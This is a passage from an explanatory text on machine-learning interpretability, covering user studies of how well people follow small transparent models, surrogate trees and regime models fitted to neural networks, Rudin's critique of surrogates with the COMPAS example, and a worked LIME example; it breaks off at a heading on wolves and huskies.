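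This reply is convincing for measured variables. If the values of "rain" come from a rain gauge, anyone who doubts the label can inspect the gauge. The label may still be wrong, as when zeros in the pneumonia data stood for normal heart rates, but people can find the mistake by checking the records. The reply is weaker for hidden variables. Some Bayesian network classifiers have intermediate variables that never appear in the data, and if an algorithm learned their tables, a plausible name for one of them is only a guess. The labels researchers give to learned features in language models have the same problem.

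A third defence of Bayesian networks is that their users know what kind of calculation produces the answers. One commenter said that it would be great progress if researchers discovered that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on an enormous set of unlabelled variables, and that anyone who uses a Bayesian network has that knowledge from the start. Even if they can't follow the sums, they know that the output is the probability of one thing given some others. Another participant partly agreed, but noted that a Bayesian network and a neural network look much alike if one compares only their diagrams and ignores the inference.

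The defence is good as long as the calculation is exact. In a large, densely connected network, exact calculation is often impractical, and the user gets an approximation whose error may be hard to judge. Wentworth's claim is therefore wrong about the sprinkler network, which is small, has variables that people can check, and allows exact answers. The claim is close to right about a billion-variable Bayesian network that an algorithm learned from data, because nobody would have time even to name all the variables.

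## Experiments on whether people can follow transparent models

Anyone can check a model's size and labels by looking at it, but finding out whether people can follow it takes an experiment. Researchers usually give people a small model, ask them to work out its output for a few cases, and record their mistakes and how long they take. Some also test whether seeing inside a model helps people make better decisions, which is often why they want a transparent model.

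### Predicting the price of a flat

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants estimated the selling prices of flats in New York, most of them with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model was:

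$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

A longer version kept these three numbers and added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Each participant saw predictions from either the two-input or the eight-input version, with the coefficients either visible or hidden, which made four groups. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. The two versions also gave the same prediction, to the nearest $100,000, for nearly all the flats, so the groups differed only in how the model looked.

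After practising on ten flats, participants in the first experiment went through twelve new ones. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two flats had odd layouts. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted about $1.5 million, far too much.

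Of the four groups, people who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw the coefficients of the eight-input model were worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients. Seeing the coefficients therefore helped people predict the model's output only when the model had few inputs.

Seeing the simple model didn't lead people to follow it more closely. On the ordinary flats, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's prediction instead of adjusting it. Those who saw the two-input model deviated from its predictions about as much as those with the hidden eight-input model deviated from theirs. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one.

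Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw them stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people with a hidden model did. The other odd flat, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. People with no model estimated its price best, and people with visible coefficients did worse than those with hidden ones. The evidence from this flat is less clear, because the visible and hidden groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction.

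The researchers then varied the procedure in three more experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did visible coefficients make people worse at correcting mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | none | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimates first | no |
| 4 | 800 | half the people got a warning about odd flats | only without the warning |

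### Why the coefficients both helped and hurt

People can estimate the model's prediction by doing arithmetic with the coefficients. To notice the mistake, they have to look at the flat itself and doubt that a third bathroom would add so much to the price when there is only one bedroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange layout.

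A second possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants had just written down their guess at the model's prediction. Those who could see the coefficients tended to guess correctly, so their number was much too high. Those with a hidden model seem to have assumed that it would allow for the odd layout. They were wrong about the model, but their guesses were lower and closer to a sensible price.

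In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They had therefore already looked at each layout and had their own figure as an anchor, and they did no worse when they could see the model's coefficients. The fourth experiment helps separate the effects of attention and anchoring. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so that anchor was gone, but people who saw the coefficients still did worse. When a red message told them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant. Anchoring on their own guesses therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a lack of attention to the flat fits the results better. "Overload" may be too strong a word for the effect of a formula with two inputs, since a mild distraction would produce the same pattern.

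A decomposable model can help someone who is looking for faults without helping the people who use it every day. These results are therefore compatible with the asthma case, in which a readable rule exposed a dangerous fault. The doctors who noticed that rule were studying the model, as were the researchers here, who found their model's weakness by reading its coefficients and designed the odd flats to exploit it. The participants, by contrast, were pricing one flat after another.

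### Counting the steps

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the yes-or-no output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a check and reported having really tried. Participants saw the tree as an ordinary diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add. Participants then had to say what the output would be if one input changed slightly, without a blank worksheet to redo the calculation.

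| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the first two rows, so the scores overstate how many participants could follow the models. If everyone who couldn't follow the model guessed, only about 54% of people ran the tree correctly and 27% the logistic regression, even though neither model had more than five inputs.

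The worksheet gave clear steps for calculating each model's output. On the original input, people followed them about equally well for both models, with no significant advantage for logistic regression over the neural network. On the changed input, they did significantly better with logistic regression, and their answers for the network were no better than guesses. Carrying out the network's steps evidently didn't teach them how its output would change with the input.

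The inputs were labeled only with the letters a to e, much like the random strings in Wentworth's thought experiment. The study therefore tests the procedure and the size of the models but not their decomposability. People who know what the inputs mean might do better on the second question, because they would have some idea of which way the output should move.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed for each prediction. Each question in a decision tree takes three: fetching a value, comparing it with the threshold, and checking whether the next node is a leaf. Two more are needed at the end, so a leaf five questions down takes 17 operations and one ten questions down takes 32. People took longer as the count rose. They also made more mistakes with trees, but accuracy showed no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks. Participants consistently failed on the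 largest neural networks, which needed more than about 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. No tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, so the failures may be due to the type of model as well as the number of operations.

A survey about trees alone supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work of one prediction. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people, including beginners and experts in data analysis, 98 questions. The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question, ahead of the number of leaves and the number of branches at each split. But the trees in the main tasks had only 3 to 11 leaves, and the size of the whole tree could matter much more to someone searching through thousands of leaves.

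### The cost of a new concept

A decision set is a list of separate if–then rules. For *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote such lists about imaginary aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The rules were for recommending food in one version and medicine in the other. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong.

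The researchers made the lists harder in three ways. They lengthened them, from two rules to ten and from two output terms to five. They repeated the relevant conditions more often. They also introduced up to five intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that the rules treat as a unit. An invented example is "sneezing, and either tired or hoarse". A list can include this whole phrase, or define it once as "feverish" and then use that name.

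New concepts slowed people down the most, by about 20 seconds overall. Greater length added about 10 seconds, and repeated conditions added a few seconds at most, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Each additional concept added about six seconds, and each additional rule added about one. None of the three clearly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

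People were slower when the concepts had names, by about 13 seconds in the medical version and 8 in the food version. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, since a name makes a rule shorter. Readers may have been slower because they had to leave the rule, find the definition and come back, or because they would rather work through one long line than two short ones.

Naming the intermediate steps is an obvious way to make a model more decomposable, but in this experiment it made the model slower to simulate. The two criteria can therefore conflict even when every name has an exact definition. The names might still be worth the extra time if they help a reader remember the model or explain a decision to someone else, but the experiment tested neither. The extra time probably also depends on how familiar the names are. A doctor doesn't need to look up "sepsis", but someone reading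 an unfamiliar name for a pattern inside a neural network is in much the same position as the participants reading about aliens.

More than half of the 900 people recruited couldn't reliably use a short list of rules after a brief tutorial. The analysis includes only 367 of them. The researchers excluded six for taking more than five minutes over a question, and the other 527 for failing to answer all three questions correctly in either of two practice sets.

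### Tables, trees and rules

Studies disagree about which format is easiest to read. According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered credit-scoring problems more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with decision trees or two kinds of rules. In the tables, every applicant matched exactly one entry. One kind of rule tested a single input at a time, and the other, called oblique, tested combinations, such as whether twice the income minus the debt exceeds some amount. Piltaver and colleagues point out that all the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats and may have found tables the most familiar.

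Different formats did best in other comparisons, several of which are listed in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021). In one, people simulated investment strategies better with trees than with a hierarchical table. In another, rules written as structured text beat both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that matched a case. In a third, people interpreted separate if–then rules more accurately and quickly than a chain of "else if" rules. A likely reason is that a rule in a chain applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so a reader can't interpret it by itself. The best format seems to depend on the task, so these studies give little support to a general ranking of trees above rules or tables.

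Model size has a more consistent effect, at least when researchers measure performance. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports that Huysmans and colleagues found people answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence when working with larger models. When researchers ask for opinions instead, people sometimes prefer larger models. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), users judged the larger models easier to understand on a dataset about labour contracts, but the smaller ones easier on a dataset about contact lenses. In a study by Kononenko (1993), medical experts rejected a tree algorithm's rules because they were too short. The experts may have been judging whether a rule gave enough reasons to be believable rather than whether they could apply it.

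### Lay people and professionals

Most participants in the larger experiments were lay people who spent less than an hour on small, artificial problems. These experiments can't show how well a doctor would read a pneumonia model after using it for a year, or how well an auditor would understand a credit model after examining it for a week. Training would presumably make the arithmetic and the formats easier, but it might not prevent the errors people made on the unusual flats, since experts can be distracted too.

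Some recent studies have included professionals. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people read four simplified models for loan decisions and fraud detection. Between 92% and 100% of the answers correctly identified how a condition affected the prediction, so all four were easy to understand at that level. Preferences differed by profession. Finance and risk staff chose a rule about the direction of each input's effect in 57% of their assessments and point-based scores in 29%. AI researchers chose the point-based forms in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. The format that seems clearest to developers may therefore be the wrong choice for a bank.

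*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a smaller test of additive models, in which 25 people read plots where the effect of one input could depend on the value of another. The participants ranged from novices to experts, and 13 rated themselves as advanced or expert. After instructions on how to read the plots, they answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. An error rate of about one in six in a group with this much experience suggests that such plots take some practice to read.

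People can also predict a model's output without understanding the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations to learn to predict an AI system's decisions. Among those who received only correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly. When asked for the rule behind the decisions, 12 of the 23 stated it correctly, 9 gave a wrong rule and 2 reported no pattern. The reverse also happened in a group whose explanations were 85% correct, where 17 people stated the rule but only 8 of them reached 80% in their predictions. A high score on a prediction test is therefore weak evidence that a particular person could explain the model or defend its decisions.

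### Language models as readers

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. In *VERBA* (2025), language models described how pairs of other models differed. They saw examples of the models' outputs and sometimes the models' internal structure as well. Seeing the structure helped most with decision trees, where accuracy improved on every dataset and exceeded 90% in some cases. Seeing the weights of a logistic regression or a neural network helped less. Slack's human participants also did best with trees, though the two tasks are too different for a close comparison.

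*ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test how well explanations help a reader predict a classifier's output. It presents this as a cheap way to run many trials before a study with people, not as a replacement for one, and cites evidence that the models' results tend to agree with those of human studies. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this evidence came from replicating only one study, with models that were already behind the best available. Its own comparison covers five human studies and 14 language models that can also take images as input.

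Even if language models and people agree closely on small transparent models, they might not agree on large ones. People lose track of long calculations because their memory and patience are limited, which is much of the reason compactness matters. A language model can take in a tree with hundreds of questions at once, so its success with such a tree wouldn't show that a person could follow it.

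## Decision trees and rules fitted to a whole neural network

In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people followed a small decision tree better than a logistic regression or a tiny neural network, so a tree is an obvious choice for a readable stand-in for a large network. A global surrogate is a single model that imitates a network on all of its inputs, not just those around one case. Researchers were already building surrogate trees in the 1990s, for networks with at most a few dozen neurons.

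### Growing a tree on a network's outputs

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes an early method called TREPAN. It grows a tree much as Breiman and his colleagues did for heart-attack patients, but each patient's label is the network's prediction rather than what happened to the patient.

An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows, because every question divides the remaining cases. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases and running the network on them. To choose a question for a branch that contains only patients over 60 with chest pain, for example, it generates more patients who fit that description, labels them with the network, and compares the candidate questions on at least 1,000 cases. One of the datasets covered only 303 heart patients, so most of the cases behind each question were artificial. The tree therefore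 partly describes how the network treats artificial patients, and because TREPAN draws each input separately, these patients may combine values that rarely occur together in real people.

The questions can be more complicated than those in an ordinary tree. For example, a single question can be whether at least two of three conditions hold, which works like a small scoring system with one point for each condition. This keeps the tree smaller, since an ordinary tree would need several questions to do the same.

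To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN calculates:

$$\text{priority} = \text{share of cases that reach the branch} \times (1 - \text{fidelity within the branch})$$

A branch that 40% of cases reach, with a fidelity of 90%, has a priority of 0.04. A branch that 2% of cases reach, with a fidelity of 50%, has a priority of 0.01, so it is split later. Craven and Shavlik stopped each tree at 15 questions, so a tree might never include a question that separates a small group of unusual patients from the rest.

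They tested the method on four tasks. The second involves promoters, which are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. C4.5 is a standard algorithm that grows a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
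| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on every task, though the difference for promoters wasn't statistically significant. They were also small, with 9 to 12 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5 on the protein-coding task. Craven and Shavlik use these counts to argue that their trees are as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they didn't test this on people.

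The fidelity figures are less impressive than they look. Two models that are right 90.6% and 87.6% of the time on a yes-or-no task would agree on about 80% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated. The promoter tree agreed with its network on 85.7%, only a little more. The percentages also imply that this tree repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes, compared with about 90% for the heart disease tree. Someone studying the promoter tree to find where the network goes wrong would therefore miss most of its errors.

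### A tree with a filter at every question

Two decades later, networks were much larger and researchers wanted surrogates for those that classify images. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a tree trained to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. Each question in the tree is a logistic regression on all 784 pixels, and its output is the probability of taking the right-hand branch. The regression's weights, called a filter, can be displayed as an image.

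The tree is "soft" because each question gives a probability instead of a yes or no. To classify a digit, Frosst and Hinton multiply the probabilities along each path and use the prediction in the most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree.

They trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions, a technique called distillation. A label might show only that an image is a 7, while the network's prediction might be a 90% chance of a 7 and an 8% chance of a 1. This extra information helps in the lower parts of the tree, which few images reach.

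Trained on the true labels alone, a tree of depth 8 classified at most 94.45% of the test images correctly. Distillation raised this to 96.76%, and the network itself reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the tree was wrong on 3.24% of the images and the network on 0.79%, so the two disagreed on at least 2.45% and at most 4.03%. On a second dataset, which describes printed letters by numerical measurements, the distilled tree reached 81.0% accuracy and the group of networks it was distilled from reached 95.9%, so the tree's fidelity was at most about 85%.

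Some of the filters are easy to interpret. In a smaller tree, one filter only has to separate 3s from 8s, and it responds to ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed. In a tree for the game Connect Four, the first filter seems to separate games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre.

But the filters fail the test of decomposability, because a single pixel's weight has no meaning that anyone could explain. A reader has to look at the whole filter and guess what it detects. The filters also make the tree much less compact than its depth suggests. A path has only eight questions, but these contain 6,272 weights, and the whole tree has about 200,000. Multiplying, adding and following the more probable path are clear steps, but nobody could carry them all out by hand in a reasonable time.

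Frosst and Hinton also do not claim mechanistic faithfulness. They write that their tree imitates the network's behaviour but "works in a completely different way". This matters less for their purpose, because they propose to use the tree instead of the network. Nobody is then misled when the tree disagrees with the network, and the tree can be judged by how often it is right.

### An exact copy with too many leaves

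A tree can also reproduce a network exactly. In Olah's two-neuron network for absolute values, only the first neuron is active when x is positive, and the output is x. When x is negative, only the second is active, and the output is −x. A tree with a single split on whether x is above 0, and the matching formula in each leaf, therefore gives the same output as the network for every number.

The same idea works for any network of ReLU neurons. With one layer of n neurons, the output is:

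$$y = c + \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,a_j\,(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here aⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active (the total in the brackets is positive) and 0 if it isn't. The other letters, apart from x, are fixed parameters. Once we know which neurons are active, every aⱼ is fixed and the formula is linear. Each pattern of active neurons therefore defines a region of inputs in which the network behaves like a linear model. In a deeper network, the first layer's pattern determines which linear formula decides whether each neuron in the second layer is active, and so on through the later layers.

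Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, turns this into a procedure. The tree asks about one neuron at a time, beginning with the first layer, and each leaf contains the linear formula for one pattern. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute the square of a number between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree had 2⁴, or 16, leaves, but many of them were impossible to reach. For instance, there is no point in asking whether x is below 0.32 when it is already known to be below −1.16. Without the impossible leaves, five were left:

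| Input x | Output of the network |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This is an excellent explanation of the network. It shows that the network didn't learn that a number and its negative have the same square. It also shows that the network outputs about −0.23 for 0.11, although a square can't be negative, and about 14.5 for 5 instead of 25.

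The method produces unreadable trees for networks of any useful size. The number of possible patterns doubles with every neuron, so 64 neurons allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which Aytekin calls intractable, and 100 neurons allow about 10³⁰. Not all of these patterns need to occur. In a one-layer network with one input, 100 neurons can divide the number line into at most 101 regions. With ten inputs the limit is about 19 trillion regions, and with a hundred or more inputs all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns may be possible. The tree reproduces the network exactly, but it is no longer compact. Even a single path has 100 questions, each of which may involve every input.

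The network is compact by comparison because it uses the same neurons in many regions. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, if the tree's questions can combine several inputs. Twenty neurons could therefore represent a tree with more than a million leaves. Rewriting a network as a tree means writing out every case separately.

Aytekin suggests removing the leaves that no training example reaches. The tree for a network trained on 60,000 images would then have at most 60,000 leaves, but it would have no prediction for a new image that belonged in one of the removed leaves. The method in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar limit. It turns decisions that a network has made into paths through a tree, so the tree is equivalent to the network for those decisions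 but may differ from it on other inputs.

The title *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* is also too broad. Many networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and Aytekin admits that an exact tree for these would need infinitely many branches. The attention layers in language models are another obstacle because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so their outputs aren't linear even within a region.

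### Fewer regions, with a linear model in each

A tree with more than 15 questions but far fewer than 10³⁰ leaves may be both readable and reasonably accurate. Even if a small tree matches the network, finding it from the network's outputs alone can take far too long. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a faster algorithm that also uses the network's internal activations. The algorithm assumes that these activations represent the tree's partial paths linearly. Its guarantee doesn't apply to networks that store information differently.

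Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, also use what happens inside a network, but they merge its regions into a manageable number. Their method, which they published in September 2026, has three stages:

1. They train a second network, with a single wide layer of 256 or 512 neurons, to imitate the original deep network.
2. They record which of these neurons are active for each training case and group similar patterns together. This gives between 10 and 150 groups, called regimes.
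3. They fit a linear model in each regime. They also train a separate logistic regression, called the gate, to explain why a case belongs to one regime and not another.

For most cases nearly all the weight goes to one regime, so a reader can explain a prediction with little more than one linear model. The method was the most accurate of the interpretable ones in their tests on tables of data, but it lost some of the original network's accuracy:

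| Dataset | Measure | Original network | REALM | Plain linear or logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals | typical error (lower is better) | 89.5 | 142.3 | 203.5 |
| House prices in California | typical error (lower is better) | 0.515 | 0.608 | 0.830 |
| Type of forest | AUC (higher is better) | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.937 |

The second network was nearly as accurate as the original on all three, with an error of 90.4 on the rentals. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from replacing its many regions with a few linear models.

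REALM is more compact than an exact tree, though not by as much as the number of regimes suggests. The model for house prices has 150 regimes, and the linear model in the largest one uses all eight inputs. If the others are similar, a reader would have to understand about 1,200 weights. An input can also have opposite effects in different regimes. The age of the houses in a district raises the predicted price in regime 16 and lowers it in regime 77, so a reader can't interpret the weight without knowing the district's regime. The gate is supposed to show which regime a district belongs to, but it did so poorly on the house prices, with an AUC of 0.738. It was nearly perfect on the other two datasets, which had 50 and 30 regimes.

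For images, the linear models work on learned features from the second network instead of pixels. Cheng and colleagues show that the regimes for MNIST correspond to styles of handwriting, such as formal, slanted and thin upright 1s. But in the largest regime the linear model used about 2,290 of the learned features, and these have no names. The soft decision tree has the same problem.

It is also hard to know what REALM explains, because Cheng and colleagues compare its predictions with the true answers, not with the original network's outputs. They also train the linear models mainly on the true answers, and use the original network only to label extra cases in small regimes. The resulting model may predict well, but its accuracy doesn't show how closely it follows the original network.

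### Matching a random forest

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (November 2026) measured agreement much more carefully in *Interpreting Random Forests*, though for random forests and not for deep networks. They tested 12 ways of turning a forest into a simpler model, on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 other datasets. They checked whether each simpler model gave the same predictions as the forest and used the same variables. In the simulations, they also knew which variables had an effect and which were noise.

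No method was best at everything. When the task was to predict a quantity, a tree with a simple additive model in each leaf, much like the regimes in REALM, had the best overall performance on new data. A method that builds a new tree to resemble the forest's trees as closely as possible gave the most compact results. In the simulations with categories, picking the forest's most typical tree best matched the forest's use of variables. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching predictions isn't enough to explain a forest, because a surrogate can give the same predictions while relying on different variables.

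A forest consists of trees, so its variables are easy to list and its structure is easy to compare with that of a single tree. A deep network usually gives some weight to every input, so a list of its variables would reveal very little. The rankings of the 12 methods may therefore be different for networks. The general warning should still apply, because matching predictions are no better a guide to the internal workings of a deep network than to those of a forest.

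### Proving that two models agree

If a surrogate and a network agree on all 1,000 randomly chosen test cases, they probably disagree on fewer than 0.3% of cases overall. This estimate applies only to cases from the same source, and the remaining disagreements may all involve the same small group of people.

Being certain that the surrogate matches the network requires a proof that they agree on every possible input. This is hard even when the surrogate is a tree with no questions that always predicts "no". Proving that this tree matches a network means proving that the network never predicts "yes". A fast way to do that would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly, and no fast general method for that is known. A computer could check all of the roughly one billion combinations of 30 yes-or-no inputs, but 100 inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many to check.

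Showing that two models differ is much easier than showing that they always agree, because one input with different outputs is enough. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that uses this to shrink large collections of trees without changing any prediction. It finds a smaller collection that agrees with the original on a short list of inputs, then searches for an input on which the two disagree. It adds any such input to the list and tries again, stopping once it proves that the two agree on every input. Some newer versions require agreement only on plausible inputs, which allows the collection to shrink further.

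Related methods can simplify a ReLU network without changing its output by finding neurons that are always active or always inactive. Vidal and Ferry note that the size of modern deep networks limits the direct use of such exact techniques. For large networks, researchers can usually only measure a simplified copy's fidelity, not guarantee an exact match.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that surrogates are the wrong tool however accurate they are. If a surrogate matched the original perfectly, people could use it instead of the original. Any other surrogate is sometimes wrong about what the original outputs, in one case out of ten if the two agree 90% of the time. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such a surrogate, or the black box it is meant to explain.

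Aytekin's experiment with squares supports the first half of this argument, because anyone who has the five formulas no longer needs the network. For larger networks, the argument holds only if the perfect surrogate is also readable. An exact tree with 10³⁰ leaves has perfect fidelity, but no one would use it in place of the network, and it doesn't make the network any easier to understand.

The second half is partly right. Anyone who can run both the network and its surrogate on a case can see whether they agree, and so knows which explanations to discard. If they disagree on a tenth of a bank's customers, the bank could tell those customers that it has no explanation for them, though they might not accept that. The more serious problem is with the other 90%, where the surrogate may reach the same output as the network in a different way. Rudin also makes this point and considers it the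 more important of the two.

Rudin also objects that when something goes wrong with a black box and its surrogate, the developer has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. In Rudin's account, ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race made a difference even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin thinks this inference may be the main flaw criminologists found in ProPublica's analysis.

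The inference can fail because COMPAS seems to be non-linear. Take an invented score that gives 10 points to anyone with three or more previous offences and 0 points to everyone else. It doesn't use race at all. Suppose that members of group A have either no offences or two, members of group B have either one or three, and the four kinds of people are equally common. The linear model that fits these scores best is:

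$$\text{score} = -2.5 + 2.5 \times \text{offences} + 2.5 \times \text{(1 if in group B)}$$

In this model, belonging to group B adds as many points as an extra offence. The linear model can't represent the sudden jump at three offences, so it uses group membership to make up for part of the error. A reader who took the surrogate for a description of the score would wrongly conclude that the score uses group membership.

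This doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. Rudin says only that it is entirely possible that the score doesn't depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history, and outsiders can't check because they can't see the formula. A score can harm one group more than another even if race isn't an input. ProPublica also compared how often COMPAS was wrong about black and white defendants, which doesn't require a surrogate.

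Rudin would prefer to replace COMPAS with a model that people can read. One such model has three rules, and predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets at least one of them:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- a person with more than three previous offences

According to Rudin, these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Readers can check whether the rules use race without fitting a surrogate, and can see that one of them uses sex.

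### Summaries for a stated purpose

Vidal and Ferry agree with Rudin that a transparent model is better where it can replace a black box, but they say that more complex models often predict better and that people then need explanations after the fact. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A summary can be useful without being exact, provided that people draw only the conclusions it can support. Mairhöfer and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a method based on what the reader wants to find out.

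One good use of a fitted tree is to look for possible faults in the network. The researchers on the 1990s pneumonia project assumed that their neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk. If they had fitted a tree to a network and found a question about asthma, they could have taken the records of real patients, changed only the entry for asthma, and run the network again. This would have shown directly how that entry affected the network's predictions. The test would have worked even if the tree was wrong about many other patients, because they would have used the tree only to decide what to check.

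The reverse inference is much weaker, since a tree might have no question about asthma even if the network uses it. If 2% of patients have asthma, a surrogate could fail to match the network's output for every one of them and still have a fidelity of 98%. A method like TREPAN, which gives priority to common cases, could easily leave them out. A surrogate is even less suitable for telling a defendant why their score was high, because the defendant needs the actual reason to contest it.

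## Linear models fitted around a single prediction

A surrogate that imitates a network only near one input can be much simpler than one that imitates the whole network. The best-known example is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME explains each prediction with a short linear model. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

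### How LIME works

LIME first divides the input into units that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. The method then has four steps:

1. Make altered copies of the input by removing units at random, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the output.
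3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which units are present, using at most K units.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which units the copy still has. The network's output is f(z), and D measures the distance between the copy and the original. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, so if σ is small, only copies very close to the original have much influence on g. To keep the explanation short, LIME picks K units with the lasso and then fits their weights.

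### A review of three words

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and the whole review is "not bad, funny". A long review has too many possible copies to try, but this one has only eight. The outputs are invented, and the weights assume that D² is the number of missing words and σ is about 0.85.

| Words left | Network's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad, funny | 0.8 | 1 |
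| not, bad | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| not, funny | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| bad, funny | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.063 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| funny | 0.9 | 0.063 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The linear model that fits these numbers best is:

$$g = 0.05 + 0.30 \times \text{not} + 0.24 \times \text{bad} + 0.16 \times \text{funny}$$

Each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. For the full review, g is 0.75, close to the network's 0.8. If K were 2, LIME would drop "funny" and attribute the high score to "not" and "bad".

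A positive weight for "bad" is correct near this review, because deleting "bad" lowers the network's output from 0.8 to 0.3. Further away, the linear model is inaccurate. It gives "bad" alone 0.29 and "funny" alone 0.21, whereas the network gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The linear model adds up a separate score for each word, so it can't express that "bad" is praise after "not" and criticism elsewhere.

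### Wolves and huskies

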